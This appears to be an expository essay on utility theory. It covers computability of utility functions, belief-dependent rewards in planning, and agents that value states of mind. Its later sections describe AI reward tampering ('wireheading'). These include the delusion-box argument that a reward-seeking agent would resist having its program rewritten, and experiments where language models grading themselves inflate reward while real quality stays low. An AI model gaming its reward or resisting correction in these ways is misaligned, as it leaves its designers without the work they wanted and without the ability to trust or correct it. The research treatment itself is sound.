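Demski's main example is an agent that gets 10 for pushing a button on any day, but −10 if it never does. We can write each possible history as an endless row of digits, with a 0 for each day without a push and a 1 for the day of the push. A program can read the row and output 10 when it finds a 1. If the row contains only zeros, the program never finishes, because after a million zeros the next digit might still be a 1. Any program that stops has read only finitely many digits, so it can't distinguish a very late push from no push.

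The difficulty would disappear if the value of pushing fell gradually. Suppose a push after n days is worth −10 + 20 × 0.99ⁿ. After 1,000 zeros, every remaining possibility is within 0.001 of −10, so the program can stop and report −10. But this agent loses a little with each day it waits, whereas Demski's agent loses nothing by waiting, as long as it pushes eventually.

Demski instead proposes applying utility directly to events, as Jeffrey and Bolker did. The agent needs only an expected utility for each event it considers, and a way to revise these expectations as it learns more. Suppose it starts with a credence of ½ that it will never push the button, ¼ that it will push on the first day, ⅛ on the second, and so on. Its expected utility is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−10) = 0. After one day without a push, its credence that it will ever push falls to 1/3 and its expected utility to −3.3. After three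 days, they are 1/9 and −7.8. The agent can calculate these values easily, without evaluating an endless row of zeros. It can also calculate that pushing now has a utility of 10, so it pushes.

Demski would go further and do without a utility function altogether. The agent would have only expectations, which it could revise in any way that didn't make it easy to exploit through bets. He admits that such an agent might put off pressing the button forever if each delay brought some benefit. It could keep believing that it would eventually stop waiting, like the person who keeps saving a bottle of wine.

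A reviewer whose comments appear with Demski's essay doubts that we need uncomputable utility functions, and argues that valuing events doesn't make them much easier to handle. In the reviewer's example, someone picks a computer program at random, and the agent pushes the button on day n if the program stops after n steps. We can check any single day by running the program for that many steps. But the probability that the agent ever pushes the button is the probability that a random program eventually stops. This number is known as Chaitin's constant, and no program can compute it. We can keep raising our lower limit for it by running more programs for longer, but we can't tell how far that limit is from the true value.

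The example is good because it keeps Demski's preference and changes only the beliefs. It shows that an agent can work with an uncomputable utility function if its beliefs are simple enough, but they may not be. The reviewer also objects that Demski hasn't specified the language in which the agent describes events, or how it should revise the values it gives them. Demski replied that he had combined separate claims for illustration. His claim that agents can value events directly doesn't depend on uncomputable functions, and it is more useful for states of mind. An agent could then assign a value to "I am calm" without searching through particles.

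### Finding the function from the preferences

A program may not be able to discover an agent's utility function from its preferences. If there are infinitely many outcomes, such as every possible length of wait, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem guarantees that the function exists but gives no general method for finding it. We found the traveller's utility for Bangkok by varying a lottery until she was indifferent. A program may never be able to confirm that she is exactly indifferent, because the next decimal place might reveal a slight preference.

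Lopez-Wild, in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem*, proves that a program can find the function under these conditions:

- The program can approximate every outcome as closely as it likes with outcomes from a list, as we approximate lengths with fractions, and can calculate how far apart the listed outcomes are.
- The agent's preferences are complete, transitive and continuous, and satisfy independence.
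- For any simple lottery, which has finitely many listed outcomes and fractions for probabilities, one procedure can list everything the agent strictly prefers to it, and another can list everything the agent likes strictly less.

The program avoids testing for indifference by bounding the utility from above and below. It might first confirm that the traveller prefers Bangkok to a 70% chance of Cardiff, and prefers an 80% chance of Cardiff to Bangkok. Then it tries 74% and 76%, and so on. It can give the utility to any accuracy we ask for without ever testing exactly 75%. The utility function is unique except for its scale and zero point, as in the original theorem, but these must now be computable numbers.

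Lopez-Wild also proves a partial converse. If a utility function is computable, the preferences it produces meet the conditions above, provided that whenever finitely many small regions cover the whole set of outcomes, a program can verify that they do. A program can do this if the outcomes are waits of between zero and ten hours, but not if waits can be arbitrarily long. Whether the converse holds without this requirement is an open question.

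In this setting every computable function is continuous, so a small enough change in the outcome can make only a small change in utility. This excludes the utility function in Demski's button example. Histories in which the button is pushed later and later approach the history in which it is never pushed, but they all have utility 10, while the history without a push has utility −10.

It also excludes surprise with a sharp cut-off, where someone is surprised only by events to which she gave a credence of exactly zero. If a program reads her credence one decimal place at a time and has read only zeros so far, it can't determine whether a later digit will be different. Surprise that grows gradually as the credence falls doesn't cause this problem.

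Computability puts no limit on how long the program takes to run. Levine considers the classical theory's assumption of unlimited computing power a serious drawback, because the number of possible courses of events grows exponentially with the number of steps. Lopez-Wild leaves the search for fast methods to later work. The theorem also covers only lotteries with stated chances, so it doesn't establish whether a program could also recover an agent's credences.

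### Rewards that depend on belief

Computer scientists calculate plans for agents whose utility depends on their own beliefs. They start from a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a model in which the agent can't see the state of the world directly. At each step the agent acts, and the state may change. The agent then receives an observation, such as a blurred image, and revises its credence in each possible state. It also receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise the total, usually with later rewards counting for less.

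In the standard model, the reward depends on the state and the action. If r(s, a) is the reward for action a in state s, the agent's expected reward is

credence in state 1 × r(1, a) + credence in state 2 × r(2, a) + …

A reward like this can't express a wish to be certain. Suppose a doctor wants to know whether a patient is ill, and knowing either answer is worth 1. Then a credence of ½ is also worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, even though she doesn't know whether the patient is ill. *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (Araya-López, Buffet et al., 2010) solved this by letting the reward be any function of the agent's credences and its action. The tenant's dread would fit this form, since it depends on her credence that she will have to leave.

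One of their rewards for certainty uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. With n states and credences b₁, b₂ and so on, the reward is

log₂ n + b₁·log₂ b₁ + b₂·log₂ b₂ + …

where a credence of zero contributes nothing. For the doctor's two states, certainty is worth 1, a credence of 90% is worth 0.53, and an even credence is worth 0. If she starts with an even credence, a test that is right 90% of the time is worth 0.53 to her whichever result it gives. A simpler reward measures how far her credences are from being equal. Designers can also add ordinary rewards and costs, so that she weighs certainty against the price of the test.

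Araya-López and colleagues defend rewarding information directly against the objection that information is only ever a means to something else. They say a designer may want to separate finding things out from using what is found. A surveillance system, for example, may have to monitor an area before anyone knows what they will do about an intruder. Levine gives another reason, drawn from a neuroscience theory in which agents value information for its own sake. Looking one step ahead for information takes much less calculation than working out everything the agent might later do with it. The person choosing a flat could do some research because she likes to know, without calculating that the research is worth 1.5.

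The shape of the reward determines whether standard planning methods still work. In an ordinary POMDP with two states, the value of any fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against the agent's credence. The highest line at each credence gives the best value the agent can achieve there, so a planner only has to store the lines that are highest somewhere. With more states, the lines become flat surfaces.

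Araya-López and colleagues prove that something similar holds if the reward is convex, meaning its graph never rises above a straight line between two of its points. Rewards for certainty normally have this shape, because they are high at the ends and low in the middle. If the reward at each point is the highest of several straight lines, the standard methods need only small changes, though they have to store more lines.

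The entropy reward is a curve, so the planner replaces it with straight lines that touch it from below. *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions For Scaling Up Active Perception* (2020) illustrates this for two states. Suppose three lines touch the curve at credences of 10%, 50% and 90%. At any credence, the highest line is at most about 0.16 below the curve. If each step's reward counts 95% as much as the one before, the errors can add up to at most 0.16/0.05, or about 3.2, out of a possible total of 20. Using more lines makes the error smaller.

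An agent may also want uncertainty, either for itself or for someone who is watching it. Someone who enjoys suspense gets the highest reward at intermediate credences, so the reward isn't convex, as these methods require. Molloy (2026), in *POMDPs with Lipschitz-Continuous Belief-Dependent Rewards Have Lipschitz-Continuous Value Functions*, replaces convexity with a limit on how steeply the reward can change as the credences change. He proves that the best achievable total then has such a limit too, so a planner can approximate it with straight-line pieces. For plans with no final step, earlier results of this kind worked only if each step counted for less than half as much as the one before, while Molloy's covers any agent that discounts the future. The entropy reward doesn't meet his condition because its slope grows without limit near certainty, but rewards that do meet it can approximate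 the entropy reward as closely as we like.

Some rewards have neither property. In *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021), one agent gets a reward only if its credence in a visitor's most likely location exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 90%, a tiny change from just below 90% to just above it determines whether the agent gets the reward. The paper's planner simulates many possible sequences of actions and observations and compares the results, so the reward can have any shape. The reward can also depend on the agent's beliefs both before and after an action, which would allow a term for relief or disappointment.

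*Anytime Incremental ρPOMDP Planning in Continuous Spaces* (2025) extends this kind of search to problems with a continuous range of possible states. With five actions and four observations at each step, there are 20 possible sequences of actions and observations after one step and about 10 trillion after ten. No planner can examine them all, so this one looks only a limited number of steps ahead and samples possible outcomes. Molloy notes that such methods still lack strong guarantees about how good the plan is after limited computation.

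## Agents that can change the state of mind they value

Planners that reward certainty usually assume that the agent can become certain only by gathering evidence. If a doctor who is rewarded for certainty could make herself sure that her patient was ill, she would get the full reward without doing a test. The same problem arises for any agent that values a state of mind and can produce it directly. People can do this to some extent by daydreaming, looking on the bright side or taking a drug, and some artificial agents can do it completely.

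### Rewarding oneself at will

In a chapter of the book *Addictions and Self-Control*, the psychiatrist George Ainslie discusses pleasures that need nothing from outside the mind. A reward makes an agent more likely to repeat whatever led to it, and Ainslie asks, "How can you be in control of the factor that controls you?" If someone can reward herself by imagining a triumph, it is unclear what stops her from doing so all day.

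His answer is that she controls what she imagines but not her appetite for it. A familiar daydream loses its force, as food does after a large meal, and the appetite needs time to recover. She would get the most pleasure by waiting, but the way people discount the future makes waiting hard. In many experiments, people and other animals have valued delayed rewards roughly according to a hyperbolic curve:

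value now = value on arrival / (1 + k × delay)

where k measures impatience. The curve rises steeply just before the reward arrives, so a small reward that is close can beat a larger one that is further off.

Suppose someone's pleasure from eating equals the square of the number of hours since she last ate, and k is 2 per hour. She has gone two hours without food. She can have a snack now and another in two hours, each worth 4 when she eats it, or wait two hours for a meal worth 16. The snacks are now worth 4 + 4/5 = 4.8 to her and the meal 16/5 = 3.2, so she snacks. But if she had made the choice four hours earlier, the snacks would have been worth about 0.75 and the meal about 1.23, and she would have planned to wait. Someone who discounted by the same percentage for every hour of delay would not change her mind in this way.

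A person can avoid snacks by leaving them at home, but she can't put her daydreams out of reach in the same way. Ainslie thinks people therefore tie imagined rewards to events that are rare and hard to predict. A solitaire player could imagine winning, or cheat, but either would spoil the suspense that makes the game worth playing. Reading ahead in a novel also spoils the suspense.

Ainslie offers this as a hypothesis, and imagination is hard to study experimentally. If he is right, a person can value a feeling highly and be free to produce it, yet get little from producing it constantly, because its value depends on an appetite they don't control. This limit may not apply to an artificial agent, which need not have appetites that run down.

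### Choosing beliefs for how they feel

Hope depends on what a person believes, so she may have a reason to believe whatever feels best. Gollier and Muermann (2006), in *Optimal Choice and Beliefs with Ex Ante Savoring and Ex Post Disappointment*, trace this idea in economics to a 1982 model by George Akerlof and William Dickens, in which people care about their beliefs as well as the facts, and choose their beliefs accordingly. In a later model by Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, optimism has a drawback, because someone who exaggerates her chances takes too much risk.

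Gollier and Muermann object that these models imply everyone is too optimistic, although many households own no shares at all. David Bell's earlier theory of disappointment had the opposite problem. In it, high expectations only make the result more disappointing, so everyone should expect the worst.

Their own model combines the two effects. Let u(x, y) be the utility of receiving x after anticipating y. It rises with what the person receives and falls with what she anticipated. If the actual odds of the payoffs x₁, x₂ and so on are p₁, p₂ and so on, she chooses y to get the highest value of

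h·u(y, y) + p₁·u(x₁, y) + p₂·u(x₂, y) + …

The first term is the pleasure of looking forward to y, and h is the weight she gives it. The other terms are her expected utility when the result arrives. To anticipate y, she adopts credences that make the gamble seem exactly as good as receiving y for certain.

For example, suppose a gamble has an even chance of paying £100 or £200, and u(x, y) is the square root of x − y/2, so that half of what she anticipated counts against what she gets. The table gives the results for four levels of anticipation:

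| Anticipated payoff | Hope beforehand | Expected utility afterwards | Total if h = 1 | Total if h = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £100 | 7.1 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 23.8 |
| £128 | 8.0 | 8.8 | 16.8 | 24.8 |
| £180 | 9.5 | 6.8 | 16.3 | 25.8 |
| £200 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 15.0 | 25.0 |

If h is 1, she does best to anticipate about £128, which requires her to believe the chance of £200 is only 35%. If h is 2, perhaps because she has longer to wait, she does best to anticipate about £180, which requires her to believe the chance is 86%. So the model can produce both pessimists and optimists, depending on h.

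Her choices respect stochastic dominance under the actual odds, because a better prize makes her better off whatever she anticipates. But they violate independence. Suppose she likes two lotteries equally, but high hopes are best for one and low hopes for the other. If a coin toss will decide between them and she won't learn the result until the end, she must choose a single level of anticipation, which can't be best for both. She therefore likes the mixture less than either lottery, although independence requires her to like it equally. Gollier and Muermann show that her preferences can also fit the Allais choices if anticipating more makes her more averse to risk.

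Chambers, Masatlioglu and Raymond (2023), in *Coherent Distorted Beliefs*, ask when distorted beliefs are at least consistent with one another. They require that an agent reach the same credences whether she distorts her beliefs and then learns that some possibilities are ruled out, or learns this first and then distorts. One way to meet this condition is to choose credences q₁, q₂ and so on that maximise expected utility minus the cost

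(1/K) × [q₁·ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂·ln(q₂/p₂) + …]

where a higher K makes distortion cheaper. The best credence in each outcome is then proportional to p × e^(K·u), its actual probability multiplied by a weight that grows with its utility.

Suppose that an agent gives an outcome with a utility of 1 four times the weight of an outcome with a utility of 0. Given an even chance of each, she puts the chance of the good one at 80%, so she is indifferent between this gamble and a certain outcome worth 0.8. Now suppose her chance of receiving whichever she chooses is halved, and she otherwise gets 0. By the same rule, the half chance of 0.8 is worth about 0.60 to her, and the quarter chance of 1 is worth 0.57. She now prefers the half chance of 0.8, so she violates independence when we describe the lotteries by their actual odds.

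In terms of her own credences, though, she maximises expected utility. Chambers and colleagues also state, without proof, that with at least three states, an agent who chooses this way sticks to her plans as she learns more if and only if her distortions have the form they describe, as they do here. So she can be consistent over time and still be wrong about the odds. They add that where objective odds exist, any distorted beliefs are open to some form of Dutch book argument, in which bets that an agent would accept guarantee her a loss. If she values the hope, she may think it is worth the money she loses.

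### Artificial agents that can alter their inputs

An artificial agent may be able to go further and change what it observes. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), consider idealised agents with unlimited computing power and a "delusion box", a device that can rewrite an agent's observations before they reach it. They give arguments, though not always full proofs, about four kinds of agent:

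| What the agent seeks | Uses the box? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | It can set its reward signal to the maximum |
| A goal that it recognises from its observations | Yes, if this is quicker | It can produce the observations that count as success |
| Correct predictions | Yes | It can replace a complicated world with a predictable signal |
| Knowledge | Not consistently | A signal that it writes itself reveals little about the world |

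The reward-seeker doesn't need to be sure the box works. Let P be the probability that it does, and let r be the average reward the agent would otherwise get, on a scale from 0 to 1. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most P·r + (1 − P), which is its value if the agent would get full reward whenever the box didn't work. The agent should use the box once P is above 1/(2 − r), which is two thirds if r is ½.

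The reward-seeker can alter its reward signal and still observe everything else, whereas the goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker have to block their observations of the world. If something in the environment could rewrite the reward-seeker's program, the reward-seeker would have a strong reason to prevent this, because a different program might stop using the box. Ring and Orseau conclude that the reward-seeker could then behave exactly like an agent that only wanted to survive.

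*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes defining utility over the agent's learned model of the world instead of over its observations. In one example, the agent observes a variable that is either true or false and can change only at every fourth step. The agent's utility is 1 at each step where its action matches the variable and 0 otherwise. If it watches the variable, it can predict correctly on three steps out of four and has to guess on the other, for an average of ¾ × 1 + ¼ × ½ = 0.875. If it replaces its observations with a signal of its own, it has to guess every time and averages 0.5. It can make itself see a match, but its model implies that this observation would no longer be good evidence that its action matched the variable.

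The agent therefore has a reason to keep observing, as long as observation improves its estimates. In a fully predictable world, it may learn everything it needs and lose that reason. Hibbard also argues that the agent won't rewrite its utility function to make deception attractive, because it would judge the change by its present function. His proof assumes that nothing else can read or alter the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only when the change is a strict improvement.

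This approach also requires the agent's model to contain whatever the designer wanted the agent to value. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* acknowledges that the agent needs an accurate model, but argues that an inaccurate one would cause simpler disasters anyway, just as someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself while trying to dry her hair.

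The short wiki article *Values* notes that if an agent's values concern its own states, such as pain, its model must include the agent itself as well as the outside world. Hibbard's proposal then gives no protection against the agent controlling those states directly. If utility depends on whether the agent is in pain, and its model correctly predicts that a drug will stop the pain, taking the drug involves no deception.

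### When training produces the shortcut

Researchers have tested learning systems that can influence their own rewards. They call such tampering "wireheading", after experiments in which rats repeatedly stimulated electrodes in their brains. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models on three tasks. In one condition, the grade that a model gave its own answer was its reward. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the reward on a summarising task rose to about 0.95 while the external quality score of its summaries stayed at about 0.05. When the reward came from the external score instead, both were about 0.20.

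The models also overrated their summaries when the grades they gave had no effect on the reward, but by much less. Africa and Ting prove that tampering is the best policy if it is always available and always earns the maximum reward, and if honest work always earns less. Each honest step then gives up some reward and gains nothing in return.

Limiting the reward did not solve the problem in one experiment. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) gave agents in a simple simulated world three "needs" that grew over time, with a reward for relieving them. The agents also got a reward for finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. An agent could earn at most 0.75 per attempt from relieving its needs, however often it did so. When agents could also reset their needs directly, they learned the task in only 2 of 80 training runs, compared with 71 of 80 without the reset.

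The agents weren't maximising their total reward. On all 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, an agent could earn at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. Most of the trained agents kept acting almost at random instead. In one setting, a penalty of 0.1 for each reset restored learning in every run. These were small test tasks, but they show that an agent can neglect a task even when its utility function doesn't make neglect the best choice.

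### Feeling that a child is safe

A parent who worries about her child may want to feel that the child is safe, want the child to be safe, or want both to be true together. People often confuse these preferences, because in ordinary life the best way to satisfy any of them is usually to protect the child. The table gives the utility of each possibility for parents who have only one of the three:

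| | The parent feels that the child is safe | The parent is afraid |
|---|---|---|
| The child is safe | Feeling: 1; safety: 1; both: 1 | Feeling: 0; safety: 1; both: 0 |
| The child is in danger | Feeling: 1; safety: 0; both: 0 | Feeling: 0; safety: 0; both: 0 |

Each preference is consistent because it gives every possibility a definite utility, and a parent can satisfy the axioms by maximising expected utility. Only the parent who wants the feeling values false reassurance as much as success.

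Suppose the child has a 50% chance of being safe if the parent does nothing. The parent can help, which raises the chance to 80%, and she will then learn whether the child is safe. Or she can take a pill that makes her feel certain that the child is safe. The parent who wants the feeling gets an expected utility of 0.8 from helping and 1 from the pill, so she takes the pill. The other two parents get 0.8 from helping and 0.5 from the pill, so they help.

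The parent who wants both decides whether to take the pill using her present credences. She knows that the pill won't protect the child, even though after taking it she would believe that she had everything she wanted. If she couldn't help the child and would otherwise be afraid whatever happened, she would take the pill, because it would raise the chance of both from 0 to 0.5. In that case, the parent who cares only about the child's safety would be indifferent to the pill.

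The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a similar question in his 1974 book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. He imagined a machine that could give us any experiences we liked, without our knowing they weren't real, and asked whether we would plug in for life. Most people say they would not, which suggests they want more than the right experiences. But in a 2010 study, Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine they were already connected and asked whether they wanted to leave. Roughly half chose to stay, and a large majority did when told their real life was in a prison.

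Some people who refuse to plug in may therefore be attached to the life they know, whether or not it is real. Staying in the machine to avoid prison doesn't prove that someone cares only about experience either. She may value reality, but not enough to accept that much misery. Both answers can come from a consistent utility function.

### Whether valuing inner states defeats itself

One objection is that an agent that pursues a feeling directly will end up with less of it, as people sometimes do. If a parent takes a pill to feel calm and neglects her child, the pill may wear off after a day and leave her with years of grief. Ainslie describes gamblers who enjoy suspense but stop feeling it if they admit that the money is only an excuse for the game. A daydreamer who indulges whenever she likes may enjoy each daydream less.

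But these are reasons to pursue the feeling differently, and an agent that wants the feeling can act on them. If the parent looks far enough ahead, her wish to feel that her child is safe gives her a reason to protect the child. If trying to relax makes someone tense, they can go for a walk and think about something else. An agent's utility function ranks the results of its actions, and it doesn't require the agent to think about the feeling while acting.

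The gambler's case is more difficult, because understanding her own motive may destroy the reward. If her suspense depends on a mistaken belief about her motive, she can't have that suspense and also fully understand the motive. If she wants both, she wants something impossible, but she can still rank the possible combinations consistently. The reward-seeker with a delusion box may not defeat itself at all, because it wants a high reward signal and gets one as long as the box and its program survive.

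The designers may still call this a failure, since they wanted the agent to do something useful. Similarly, we can condemn a parent who takes the pill and leaves her child in danger, even if her preferences are consistent. If she wants only to feel that the child is safe, she has acted consistently on an appalling preference. If she wants the child to be safe and knows that helping would make this more likely, taking the pill goes against what she wants. We could learn which she wants by asking whether she would give anything up to protect the child from a danger she would never hear about.
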